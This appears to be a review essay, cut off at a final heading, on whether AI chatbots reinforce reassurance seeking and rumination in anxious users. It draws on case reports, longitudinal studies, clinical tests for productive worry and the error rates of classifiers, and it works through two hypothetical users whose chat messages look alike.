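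One proposal for studying the problem is to count "reassurance episodes" instead of hours of use. An episode is a question driven by the urge to remove uncertainty, and the reply to it. Researchers can then measure how fast the reply came, how much hedging it contained, how closely it matched the fear, and how often the person returned to the same worry. Counting episodes would distinguish Maya from her twin even if both spent the same amount of time with the assistant.

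Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning, and they propose trials that would. Their argument relies on the similarity between a chatbot's answers and a relative's. When relatives take part in rituals, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. The comparison could fail if, for instance, people give less weight to a chatbot's reassurance than to a person's.

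### Help that ends when the task does

An assistant's speed and patience can also be useful. A patient who has trouble starting tasks may rely on an assistant to draft emails or organise information, and Zaboski and colleagues warn therapists not to take that help away when treating reassurance seeking. A patient who finished treatment unable to write an email would have exchanged one impairment for another. Zaboski and colleagues expect ordinary, practical use to be the most common pattern, even among people with OCD and related disorders.

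Their main test for telling practical help from reassurance is how the person knows when to stop. Practical help ends when a task is finished, while reassurance ends when the person feels a certain way. Maya's twin stops when she has submitted her written response, but Maya stops when an answer feels right and has to start again when the feeling wears off. The test also explains how a helpful activity can turn into a ritual. A patient might use a chatbot once to plan exposure exercises, or might keep revising the plan until it seems "just right."

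They also consider what happens to the doubt. If Maya rehearses what to say to her manager, she still doesn't know how the manager will react, so talking to the manager can still teach her something. They also consider whether she needs less help over time. For people in treatment, Zaboski and colleagues would also ask whether using the assistant carries out a plan agreed with the therapist or replaces that plan with a second opinion.

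Nobody has yet shown that these distinctions work reliably in practice. They would also be harder for an assistant to apply than for a therapist, because an assistant can usually tell that a user has stopped writing but not why.

### Reports from patients and users

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes the case closest to Maya's. The patient, whom Armstrong calls Hailey, is a woman in her mid-20s with generalized anxiety disorder and depression. She began using ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers. Two years later, she was using it for about 90% of her professional emails. She would ask, "Does this read as aggressive?", make a change, and ask, "How about now?" She also uploaded text messages from a new partner to find out whether he was losing interest.

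She used ChatGPT more when she was uncertain. She turned to it several times a day while applying to graduate school or going through a breakup, but could go days without it at calmer times. She used it to analyze long texts mostly to save time, and she didn't use it for choosing gifts or planning birthdays, where she trusted her own judgement. Asking it to predict whether she would get into graduate school made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop.

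Hailey knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. She then asked, "Are you just saying that?" Replies that began by warning her they would be hard to read seemed more credible, but she kept asking for confirmation. Her case suggests that knowing about sycophancy doesn't necessarily stop a user from repeatedly seeking reassurance, and can add doubt about the answer's sincerity to her original doubt.

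Hailey felt more confident while using ChatGPT, but over time she lost confidence in her own abilities. She had once written essays in a few hours and now stared at an empty screen. She and her therapist concluded that she had lost confidence more than skill. Armstrong doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Hailey had sought reassurance from other people long before she used it, and the account relies on her own reports and her clinician's observations.

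In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) looked for similar experiences in 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. Thirty-one described compulsively seeking reassurance from AI, confessing to it, or asking it to make decisions. One person said that Google also gave reassurance, but not about the specifics, and that being able to ask ChatGPT anything made it very hard to stop. Another searched the web while spiraling, and the AI answer at the top of the results gave them something new to obsess over.

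Some posters deliberately used a chatbot to spare other people. One wrote that friends probably thought the problem had improved, because the questions now went to ChatGPT instead of to them. Taking the questions to a chatbot in this way hides the habit from the people most likely to notice it.

These posts can't show how common the problem is, because Barkhuff took the first 100 suitable results from searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT", and people are more likely to ask a forum for help with a habit they want to break. Barkhuff, who also has OCD, coded them all alone. A few posts were counterexamples. One person said that reassurance from AI always ended the spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had refused to keep answering reassurance questions.

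Vecchione and colleagues, at the Data & Society Research Institute, ran a longer study of 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave an initial interview, and over six months smaller groups of seven or eight kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave exit interviews. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails, and began discussing personal problems without noticing the change. One participant noticed only when wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting.

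Participants valued having someone to talk to immediately and cheaply, without feeling judged, and said that chatbots helped them put feelings into words. They also described dependency and one-sided validation, and often kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks. Several couldn't afford therapy, and others had friends but worried about wearing them out. This matters to the friction theory because a friend's fatigue is one of the things that would normally interrupt the questioning, so people who are most afraid of being a burden may be the first to lose that limit. But for some participants, the realistic alternative to a chatbot was having nobody to talk to, rather than a wise friend who sets limits.

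### Whether dependence leads to distress

Reports like these don't show whether the anxiety or the chatbot use came first. Anxious people seek more reassurance in general, so they would probably use chatbots more even if chatbots did them no harm. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* has the same limitation, because the studies it reviews link problematic chatbot use to social anxiety, loneliness and rumination at a single point in time.

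Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Depression and anxiety in spring predicted dependence on AI in autumn, after adjusting for dependence in spring, with standardised coefficients of 0.104 and 0.078 respectively. Dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in autumn after adjusting for spring symptoms (both coefficients were 0.018). Adolescents who used AI to escape their problems or avoid loneliness tended to become more dependent, while those who used it for information or entertainment did not.

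The result is evidence against a large effect of dependence on distress, but not against a small one. The reported p-values imply that the true coefficient could be as high as about 0.045, which Huang and colleagues would class as small. Their questionnaire counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI, and in 2022 few adolescents could have had long conversations with anything like today's chatbots. Nagata and colleagues conclude that symptoms precede AI dependence more consistently than they follow it, but the longitudinal evidence they cite is Huang and colleagues' study.

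Two newer studies by one team reached different results. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) followed 1,451 Chinese students from January to June 2026 and found no significant direct link between dependence on AI and anxiety five months later. More dependent students scored slightly lower on experiential avoidance, the opposite of what an avoidance theory would predict. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) followed 865 undergraduates from November 2025 to May 2026 and found that more dependent students were more distressed six months later, with a coefficient of 0.284.

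Neither study measured anxiety or distress at the start. The students who were more distressed in May might already have been more distressed in November, and their distress might have led them to rely on AI, as Huang and colleagues' results would suggest. The lack of a link in the other study is just as hard to interpret.

All three studies also measured something broader than repeated reassurance, which is what the theory is about. A student who relies on AI for coursework can score high on dependence, while a person who asks about the same email every night may not consider herself dependent. Repeated reassurance could therefore cause harm that barely shows up in such data.

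### Experiments on relief

Randomised experiments, which can separate cause from effect, have so far mostly shown chatbots helping or making no clear difference. *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes one by Meilan Hu and colleagues with 150 university students in Singapore. Each student vented about a recent irritation twice, a week apart, once to an empathetic chatbot and once by writing in a Word document for ten minutes. They felt less anger and frustration after using the chatbot than after writing. Sadness, loneliness and perceived social support did not differ significantly.

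The relief fits what many users report. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, respondents described chatbots as an empathic sounding board for venting and exchanging ideas. But immediate relief is also part of the reassurance cycle, so it can't show whether the conversation helped in the long run. The students also described an irritation to the chatbot only once, whereas Maya keeps asking the same question.

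*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found a longer-lasting benefit from a single structured chatbot session. The chatbot had the user recall a specific painful belief, offered an interpretation that contradicted it, and then checked whether the user's feelings had changed. A week later, users were less distressed than people who had only completed assessments, and exploratory results suggested a smaller advantage after a month. This supports the view that directly addressing the content of a belief can help, at least when the conversation has a planned end. However, the chatbot was designed for this purpose, and the comparison group had no conversation, so some of the benefit may have come simply from talking.

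There is less evidence on ordinary assistants. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared an AI therapy app with ChatGPT in a feasibility trial. Anxiety fell slightly in both groups, but neither change was statistically significant or large enough to matter clinically. Feasibility trials mainly test whether a larger trial would be practical, so this result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

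None of these experiments randomly assigned anxious people to receive either repeated answers to the same question or some other response, which is the comparison needed to assess Maya's case. The mechanism by which a sixth answer could sustain her worry is plausible, and many people describe experiencing something like it, but nobody has estimated how large the effect is or shown that it occurs in people without a disorder.

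## Signs of rumination in what a user writes

An assistant judging whether Maya is ruminating has to start with her words, the order she wrote them in, and perhaps the time she sent them. It can't see her face or hear her voice.

One way an assistant can look for rumination is to check the latest message alone, then the whole conversation, and then, if it has memory, earlier conversations. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on real chats. It draws on recordings of people thinking aloud and on tests that clinicians give worried people. Both are more useful for describing rumination in general than for identifying it in a particular person.

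### What rumination sounds like

In *The think aloud paradigm reveals differences in the content* (2021), Raffaelli, Mills and colleagues had students sit alone in a plain room for ten minutes and say whatever came into their heads. In the larger of two studies, 51 students also filled in a short questionnaire on brooding. Raters divided each transcript into thoughts, about 29 per student, and scored them for mood, subject and whether they were about the past or the future.

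Students who scored higher on brooding talked more negatively and more about the past, and used words such as "I" and "me" more often. Their negative thoughts lasted longer and were less likely to be followed by a positive one. Among students high in brooding, the more negative a thought was, the more similar in meaning their later thoughts were to it, as measured by software. Something similar may be happening if Maya's questions narrow from the whole email to a single phrase.

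These links are too weak to identify individuals who brood. Raffaelli and colleagues tested 29 correlations with brooding, and the nine significant ones were all between 0.29 and 0.36 in size. Students high in brooding also said less overall, so a long, anxious message isn't in itself a sign of brooding. Counting pronouns would not help much either, because "I" made up nearly a tenth of the average student's words.

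Maya's case also involves a stressful event. Int-Veen, Fallgatter and colleagues (2026) added one to the method in *Rumination Out Loud?*. They recorded 58 healthy adults, mostly in their twenties, thinking aloud for ten minutes before and after a standard stress test. In the test, participants gave a job-interview speech to two people in white coats who never smiled or nodded, then counted backwards in 13s, starting again after each mistake. Two of the researchers scored the transcripts for four kinds of thinking.

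After the test, people went over their bad performance more and speculated more about its consequences. Habitual ruminators did not differ significantly from other people on those two scales, though they did dwell more on feeling bad. Similarly, in an earlier study that Raffaelli and colleagues describe, anxious, depressed and healthy adults all became more negative and changed topic less often when prompted to worry aloud. So most people will probably sound like ruminators for a while after a bad moment at work.

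Even the two trained raters found the transcripts hard to judge. Their agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, depending on the kind of thinking they were rating, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters' scores and the participants' own questionnaires showed a change after the stress test, but software that scored positive and negative words detected none.

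The raters' scores after the test also had almost no relation to how much participants said they were ruminating at that point. Changes in a person's score matched changes in her own report much better, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 for the three negative kinds of thinking. These results are an odd pair and come from one small study, but if they hold up, an assistant would get more information by comparing Maya's writing with her usual writing than with a typical ruminator's.

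Speaking may also have calmed people. Participants' self-reported rumination rose less than in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which people rested without talking, and one participant remarked that talking seemed to empty the mind. This explanation is a guess, because the 2026 study had no silent comparison group. But someone who sends an assistant one long, unhappy message may simply be venting.

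### Clinicians' tests for useful worry

In *What is Productive Worry?*, the cognitive therapist Leahy (2008) calls a worry productive if the person can turn it into an action today that would reasonably help solve the problem. Before a trip to a meeting in Washington, productive worry is a to-do list that includes reserving the train and hotel and packing the slides. A student with an exam next week can study tonight, but can do nothing tonight about the possibility of ending up homeless. Leahy doesn't tell people that their fears are groundless. Someone with unfamiliar aches may be ill, and the productive response is to call the doctor.

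The Canadian psychologist Michel Dugas separates worries about current problems from worries about hypothetical ones. His treatment for generalized anxiety disorder targets intolerance of uncertainty, meaning how badly a person reacts to not knowing. *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Emotion Dysregulation as Predictors of Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes this intolerance as the core factor in his model of the disorder. A programme for parents of children treated for cancer divides worries similarly. According to *Internet-Administered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Common Mental Health Difficulties in Parents*, worrying about infection can be highly productive if it leads parents to keep the child away from sources of infection. Worrying that the cancer will return, without a particular reason to expect it, can't produce a solution.

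*Rumination-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Watkins, 2023), a set of client handouts, uses the example of a car that won't start to illustrate two kinds of question. The driver can ask a concrete question, "Why isn't the car starting?", or an abstract one, "Why is this happening to me?" Watkins also advises balancing thinking with action, since thinking won't start the car unless someone looks under the bonnet.

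The same handouts warn against goals that consist of something *not* happening, such as not upsetting people, because such goals have no clear end point. Maya's goal of not having offended her manager is an example.

In the Society for a Science of Clinical Psychology's *Transcript of interview with Dr. Edward Watkins*, Watkins adds a check of whether the listener can picture what happened, which also works well for written messages. "He insulted me" fails because it could describe a remark, a gesture or an unanswered email. Without that detail, an assistant doesn't yet have enough information to judge whether the user is exaggerating the event.

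This Way Up's *Three Rules of Thumb* (2024), a worksheet from an Australian provider of online treatment, covers many of the signs of rumination in three questions. Is the thinking leading to a decision, plan or action? Has it gone on for more than 30 minutes? Can the question be answered, and can the person do something about the problem? The time limit is the hardest to apply in a chat, because working on a difficult letter can easily take an hour.

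The rules can also give different answers about the same person. This Way Up's *Relief from the Revolving Door of Worry and Rumination* describes Steve, who argued with his partner about how to spend their weekends and has replayed the argument every night for a week. He has no plan and has spent far too long on it, but he can do something about the disagreement. Steve therefore keeps thinking about weekends but stops replaying the argument. An assistant would have misread him if it had assumed that someone with a real problem can't also be ruminating.

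The University of Mainz's *Tips for dealing with rumination* (2023) recommends that people watch their thoughts for two minutes, then ask themselves whether they have understood something new, moved towards a solution or come to feel less bad. Answering no to all three suggests brooding. Reassurance complicates this test, since Maya would pass it because each answer from the assistant makes her feel better for a few minutes.

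### Stage one: the message

The most familiar sign is a "why" question about the self. Watkins's (2016) treatment manual, *Rumination-Focused Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, gives examples from patients, such as "Why can't I get things right?" Many compare the person with other people or with how they used to be. Ward, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2003) note that the more someone asks such a question in a low mood, the more likely they are to find a negative answer.

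Chains of "what ifs" are a second sign. The student in Leahy's example imagines failing the exam, then losing her place, then her home, then her parents' support. By the end, she is worrying about things she can't study for.

Demands for certainty often accompany questions that nobody could answer. *Why You Worry*, from the website of Leahy's clinic, gives "Do you think that Susan doesn't like me?" as a typical request for reassurance. An assistant can't know, because it has never met Susan. But people can seek reassurance excessively without demanding certainty. Six of the ten people with OCD whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed mentioned needing certainty, while this need played no part for those with health anxiety.

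The final sign at this stage is that no decision depends on the answer. It is easy to see this sign where it is absent, because people often don't mention the decision they are trying to make.

All five signs are common in ordinary anxiety. They also tend to appear together, so four signs in a message aren't four times as informative as one. A single message therefore justifies little more than paying closer attention to the next one.

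### Stage two: the conversation

Once the user sends a second message, the assistant can check whether she has built on the first answer, corrected it or asked for it again in other words. *Why Using ChatGPT or AI for OCD Reassurance Can Make OCD Worse*, by Forward Thinking Psychological Services, a clinic that sells OCD treatment, lists rewording a question until the answer feels right as one sign that someone is using a chatbot for reassurance. It also lists comparing answers from several chatbots, which no single chatbot could detect.

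New details can make a repeated question look different, but they matter only if they could change the answer. For example, the answer wouldn't change if Maya added that she sent the email at 9:14, but it might if she added that her manager had asked her the day before to stop chasing people for figures.

Relief followed by fresh doubt is more informative, because it suggests that the answer helped only briefly. Watkins noticed something similar when he used standard cognitive therapy with patients who ruminated heavily. He would help a patient challenge one negative thought, and another would take its place, often beginning "Yes, but". He compares this to trying to stop a waterfall by catching one drop at a time. In a chat, "yes, but" often follows a suggestion, and the user rejects one option after another without trying any.

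Watkins also describes a sign that he missed in his own early sessions. He and his patients had interesting discussions about the big issues in their lives, but large parts of the session passed with no sense of progress, and the patients' symptoms did not improve. A chat can go the same way, with long, thoughtful messages on both sides. The assistant can ask what the last five messages have produced, such as a fact, a draft, a decision or something the user has done.

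How the user treats the reply is harder to interpret. In Halldorsson and Salkovskis's study, people with health anxiety often dismissed the answer almost at once, but people with OCD listened very carefully and watched for signs that the other person meant what they said. Among the 53 patients in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, those with more severe symptoms were more careful in this way. A user who examines every word of a reply and a user who ignores it could both be seeking reassurance, so an assistant can't infer much from either habit.

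### Stage three: earlier conversations

An assistant with memory can look for a pattern over days or weeks. In the Society for a Science of Clinical Psychology interview, Watkins says he asks patients how often they ruminate, how long an episode usually lasts, how long the worst one lasted, how much control they had and how much it interrupted their lives. An assistant could estimate the first three from its records, but only for rumination that appears in the chat. It would have to ask about control and interruption. Without asking, it could miss early improvement, because Watkins finds that a patient's sense of control often improves before the frequency does.

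He also looks for regular triggers, such as lying in bed before sleep. A user who asks about a different message every night at 1 a.m. may have a habit that no single conversation would reveal. Another possible sign is that the user doesn't mention a feared event once it has passed. If Maya was terrified of Thursday's meeting and on Friday is terrified of something else, she may not have registered that the meeting went well.

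Records like these are unreliable. A user who starts a new chat each time, or turns memory off, will seem to be asking for the first time. If two people share an account, their questions may look like one person's. A stored note that "this user seeks reassurance" could also do harm when she has a real problem, because the assistant could attribute her questions to a need for reassurance.

The signs from all three stages have ordinary explanations:

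| Stage | Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | "Why" question about the self | "Why do I always come across like this?" | Several people have told her the same thing, and she wants to change it |
| Message | Chain of "what ifs" | "What if she's annoyed? What if it comes up in my review?" | She is preparing for a meeting where these things may come up |
| Message | Demand for certainty | "Are you completely sure?" | The first answer was vague, or the assistant has been wrong before |
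| Message | Question no one could answer | "What does she really think of me?" | She means "How would most people read this?", perhaps in her second language |
| Message | No decision pending | She has already sent the email | She is deciding whether to apologise and hasn't said so |
| Conversation | Same question reworded | "But would *you* find it rude?" | The answer missed her point, or she is working in a second language |
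| Conversation | New detail that changes nothing | "I sent it at 9:14, if that matters" | She doesn't know which facts matter in an unfamiliar system, such as a complaints procedure |
| Conversation | Relief, then renewed doubt | "Thanks, that helps. But…" | She is being polite before an ordinary follow-up question |
| Conversation | Options rejected untried | "Yes, but that won't work" | It won't work, for a reason she hasn't given |
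| Earlier conversations | Same worry returns | The email comes up again on Tuesday | Something new has happened |
| Earlier conversations | Same question about different events | "Does this sound rude?" every week | Her job involves delicate emails, or she is new to the language |
| Earlier conversations | Requests at the same late hour | One in the morning, most nights | She works shifts |
| Earlier conversations | No report of what happened | She never mentions the meeting again | Few people think to update a chatbot |

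### Why function matters more than form

The question "Does this sound rude?" doesn't by itself show whether a user is just editing an email. One user may read the answer, soften a sentence and press send. Another may get the same answer, feel better for a few minutes and ask again. The second user may be performing a compulsion, a repeated act that brings brief relief from a fear.

Clinicians deal with this through functional analysis, which means working out what a behaviour does for a person by recording what comes before it (the antecedent) and after it (the consequence). In an example from Watkins's interview, someone starts to feel irritable, ruminates about being oversensitive, and ends up feeling low but no longer irritable. If this happens repeatedly, the rumination may be a way of controlling anger. Debating whether the person really is oversensitive would miss that, and learning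 to be assertive might make the rumination unnecessary.

Relief may sustain rumination, not just reassurance seeking, according to the theory behind *Reducing Stress and Preventing Depression (RESPOND)*, a trial of Watkins's treatment with university students. In *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy*, a Japanese trial of guided self-help, participants study what happens before and after they ruminate rather than the content of each thought.

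Users can also disguise a request for reassurance. Most of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's participants usually asked for reassurance directly, but some hid it. One woman who was unsure whether she had turned off the bathroom taps would call someone in to see a tap "doing something really weird". After they looked, she could walk away, because responsibility for the taps was no longer hers alone. A user seeking reassurance about an email could similarly ask an assistant to write a guide to polite workplace email, using her own message as the example. A filter that searched for "Are you sure?" would miss this request, and it would wrongly flag a pharmacist checking a dose.

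People can't always tell what purpose their own thinking serves. Andrew, the patient in Hagen and Kennair's account of metacognitive therapy, sometimes wondered whether he was ruminating, reflecting or solving a problem. Hagen and Kennair think rumination usually mixes past failures, future worries and attempts at solutions or more realistic thoughts. They treat all such extended thinking in response to a trigger as counterproductive. An assistant can't adopt that rule, because an hour spent preparing for a hearing would also count as counterproductive.

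An assistant has an advantage over a questionnaire because the user's next message is often the first evidence of what its reply did. This is a good reason to answer the first request properly. Anyone would have reason to ask again after a vague answer, so the repetition would reveal little about the user.

### Maya's six messages

Maya pastes an email into the chat that reads, "As I mentioned on Monday, I can't finish the report without the March figures. Please send them by Thursday." She writes, "I sent this to my manager this morning. Does it sound rude?" The assistant goes through the wording and tells her it is brief but polite. At this point it may infer that she wants an outside opinion. She has already sent the email, but she could be deciding whether to follow it up.

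Her second message is, "Isn't 'as I mentioned' a bit passive-aggressive, though?" An editor would narrow the question to one phrase like this, but so might someone who is brooding. If the first answer didn't discuss that phrase, she has good reason to ask. The assistant may infer that she is still uneasy.

An hour later Maya writes, "She's replied. It just says 'Noted.' Does that change anything?" The reply is new but weak evidence about how her manager took the email, since busy people often write "Noted." Anyone would notice a one-word reply from a manager, though Maya may also be watching for signs of coldness. The assistant should look at the email again with the reply in mind, but it can say only that the wording is still polite and the reply could mean several things.

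The fourth message is different: "OK, that helps, thank you. But what if she was already annoyed with me? What if she brings it up in my review?" The user goes from relief to doubt within one message, and her questions have shifted from the email in front of the assistant to her manager's state of mind, which the assistant can't observe. Both fears are hypothetical. The assistant may now seriously consider that its answers are serving as reassurance, though it should also remember that people commonly speculate about consequences after a stressful event.

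The assistant reassures her about the wording again and suggests that she talk briefly to her manager tomorrow. She answers, "Yes, but that would make it weird. Can you read it again as if you were her and tell me honestly whether it's rude?" She has rejected an option without trying it and has reworded her first question. The only new fact since the start is one word from her manager, and she has no plan. Reassurance seeking is now the best explanation of the conversation, although she may be right that raising the subject would be awkward, since she knows her manager and the assistant doesn't.

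Her sixth message reads, "Are you sure it wasn't rude? Why do I always come across like this?" She wants certainty she can't have, and her second question is about her character rather than the email. Neither the email nor the circumstances have changed since the last reading, so the assistant may infer that another reading would give her no new information.

The assistant shouldn't infer that she has OCD or an anxiety disorder, because six messages in one day can't show that. It also shouldn't infer that her job is safe, because she has said nothing about her history with this manager and the assistant hasn't asked.

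### The same questions with a job at stake

Suppose a second woman sends the same email and opens with the same message as Maya. No method of reading text could distinguish the two women by that message.

Her second question is, "Would other people read 'as I mentioned' as aggressive?" In hindsight, "other people" is a clue that she is thinking about how the email would look to someone outside the exchange. At the time, the assistant has no reason to read it that way. It may infer only that she is still uneasy, as it did with Maya.

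Her third message says, "She's replied and copied in HR. Does that change anything?" Maya asked the same question, but this time the new detail could change a great deal, although not the tone of the email. HR might be there for a routine reason or because her manager is making a complaint. The assistant may infer that it no longer knows what kind of conversation this is. If it only checks the wording again, it will overlook HR's involvement.

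Next she writes, "OK, that helps, thank you. But what if they say it was misconduct? What if I lose my job?" This has almost the same form as Maya's fourth message, and *Why You Worry* uses "Do you think that I'll get fired?" as an example of reassurance seeking. Losing her job is also hypothetical, so a crude use of Dugas's distinction would dismiss her fear. But the fear follows from a current problem, and "misconduct" is a word employers use in formal procedures. The assistant may infer that the threat could be real and that it needs to find out.

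When the assistant suggests talking to her manager, she replies, "Yes, but the letter says I can't discuss it with her. Can you read it again as if you were the person investigating and tell me honestly whether it's rude?" She has a good reason to reject the suggestion, and her mention of the letter and the investigator shows there is a formal process. She wants a second reading because a different person will judge it, and an investigator may well notice things that a friendly colleague would forgive.

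Her last message is, "Are you sure it wasn't rude? My written response is due on Friday, and I have to say whether I accept the complaint." Like Maya, she can't be certain, but she has to make a decision by Friday, and an honest assessment of the email's weak points would help. By Leahy's test, her worry is productive, because she can start drafting today. If she sends the response and comes back on Saturday to ask whether it sounded rude, the assistant will have to consider the question again.

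An assistant that only counted signs would score the two women almost equally. Both reworded the question, imagined bad outcomes, thanked the assistant and then doubted it, turned down a suggestion and asked it to be sure. But only the second woman gave facts about her situation: HR, a letter and a Friday deadline. The assistant therefore needs to look for such facts before it counts signs, and to ask about them if the user hasn't mentioned any. If it had decided after the fourth message, it would have classed the second woman as a worrier just before she mentioned the letter.

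## How often an assistant's judgement will be wrong

Nobody appears to have measured how often an assistant mistakes a request like the twin's for rumination, or how often it misses rumination like Maya's. In the first mistake, a false positive, the assistant treats a genuine request for help as part of the problem. In the second, it gives the user another analysis that may keep her worrying.

The closest evidence gives a rough idea of how hard this judgement is. It comes from software that researchers have trained to label social media posts, and from classifiers that AI companies and academics run on real chatbot conversations.

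### Labelling rumination in posts

In *ReDepress* (Agarwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), three clinical psychologists labelled posts by 204 Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed with depression. The psychologists gave each post one label: brooding ("Why do bad things always happen to me?"), reflection ("What can I do differently next time?") or no rumination.

The researchers then trained language models to predict the majority label. They scored the models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The best score for rumination was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for interpretation bias (a tendency to read ambiguous events as good or bad) and 0.82 for memory bias (a tendency to remember events as good or bad). Only attention bias had a lower best score, at 0.73.

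An assistant without special training for this judgement is more like the three general-purpose models that the researchers tested with instructions alone. The best of these scored 0.57 for rumination and labelled 59% of posts correctly. All three were open models from 2024 and 2025, so current assistants may do better.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that rumination and attention bias are subtler in text than interpretation bias and memory bias. The three psychologists also struggled to judge rumination, and full agreement among them was only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect. One difficulty is that someone can brood and reflect in the same post, but the psychologists had to pick whichever seemed dominant.

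Disagreement among the psychologists can't fully explain the models' lower scores on rumination, because the psychologists agreed almost as little about memory bias (0.18), which the models labelled more successfully. The mix of labels also affects the scores. About 86% of posts had no interpretation bias, so a model could score well by giving nearly every post that label. This would work less well for rumination, where the most common label, reflection, covered only 52% of posts. The scores may therefore exaggerate how much harder rumination is to label, but a model that mislabels a quarter of posts would still make many mistakes in conversations.

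People can agree much more closely when the question is narrower. Chen, Cheng and Gong (2020), in *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect*, studied users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, who had reported a recent stressful event in a survey. Annotators marked whether each post contained rumination about such an event, with an agreement of 0.80. In 151 posts from seven people who had been through a breakup, they found rumination in 23%, all of it about the breakup.

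Knowing what had happened probably made the posts easier to interpret. "I can't move on" is ambiguous on its own but fairly clear when the writer has just lost a partner. An assistant would find Maya's messages easier to judge if it knew what had happened at work. The sample is tiny, though. Some of the ruminating users also wrote about coping, for example by telling themselves to work hard and stop daydreaming, so even a correct label might not show which part of a message deserved a practical answer.

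### Why detecting anxiety isn't enough

Software can detect anxious writing more accurately than rumination, at least in favourable conditions. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) trained a simple statistical model on 286,994 Reddit posts, half from forums such as r/Anxiety and half from general forums such as r/AskReddit. When tested on users whose posts were not in its training data, the model identified 86% of the anxiety-forum posts, and 93% of the posts it flagged came from those forums.

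The strongest cue was how often the writer used words such as "I" and "my." Two measures of these words were enough for an F1 of 0.87. But each post's label depended only on where the writer had posted it. A user who asked r/Anxiety how to find a therapist would count as anxious, even if the question was useful.

The model therefore estimates whether a post reads as though it came from an anxiety forum. It does not estimate whether another answer would help, which depends on what the user has already heard and what she will do next. The twin might well trigger an anxiety detector, because she is frightened and writing about herself, but she still needs help with her response. Maya could write, "Could you check the second sentence once more?" This sounds calm and contains no first-person pronoun, but it might be her seventh request.

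### Classifiers on real conversations

AI companies have run classifiers for distress and dependence on far more conversations than any clinician could read, but the classifiers' categories only partly overlap with rumination.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used classifiers to analyse over 3 million conversations. One classifier flags possible dependence on the model for emotional validation or support. Another flags "problematic use," meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy interaction, which is closer to Maya's case. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and acknowledge that the classifiers will sometimes be wrong. They intend the results to describe patterns across users, not to describe any one conversation precisely.

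They also found that the version that checks each message separately is more likely to produce false positives in long conversations, because one positive message marks the whole conversation. If such a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages at random, it would flag about a quarter of harmless conversations with six user messages and nearly two-thirds of those with twenty. It could flag the twin just because she spent an hour working on her response.

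According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI is concerned about exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It separately estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in measurement can change the estimates substantially. It does not give precision or recall for the classifiers it used.

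Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, on scales from "none" to "severe." About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Their scale for reliance runs from habitual checking, which they class as mild, to being unable to function without AI. Maya would probably be rated mild at most. The twin could be rated higher for vulnerability than Maya, because the moderate level includes acute distress and major life disruption. A company that used vulnerability as a stand-in for rumination could therefore flag the twin instead of Maya.

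The checks on the classifiers leave room for error. A first screening step discarded roughly one in ten of the conversations with at least moderate signs of concern before they reached the main classifier. The main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between habitual checking and having difficulty functioning.

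One of their classifiers was meant to detect users who treated the AI as an authority, for instance by calling it "Master," but it also flagged users who made the AI call *them* "Master." A rumination detector might similarly match on wording and flag "Are you sure?" from someone checking a legal deadline.

The most relevant published error rate comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which used a classifier to sort conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into asking, doing and expressing. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that a human reader considered expressive, but the reader agreed with only 35% of its expressive labels. Many of the conversations it mislabelled as expressive were practical requests in which the user had also disclosed something personal, like the twin's messages. The human check covered only about 50 conversations per country, so the 35%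 is a rough estimate.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used categories closer to what an assistant needs: distress with an external trigger, distress that comes from within, and requests for help with personal struggles. Two researchers labelled the user's message and the chatbot's reply in 300 exchanges, and their agreement score was 0.66. An AI model scored 0.70 with one researcher and 0.59 with the other. Since the model agreed with each researcher roughly as well as they agreed with each other, a better model might not help much unless the researchers first agree on what the categories mean.

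### Why most flags could be wrong

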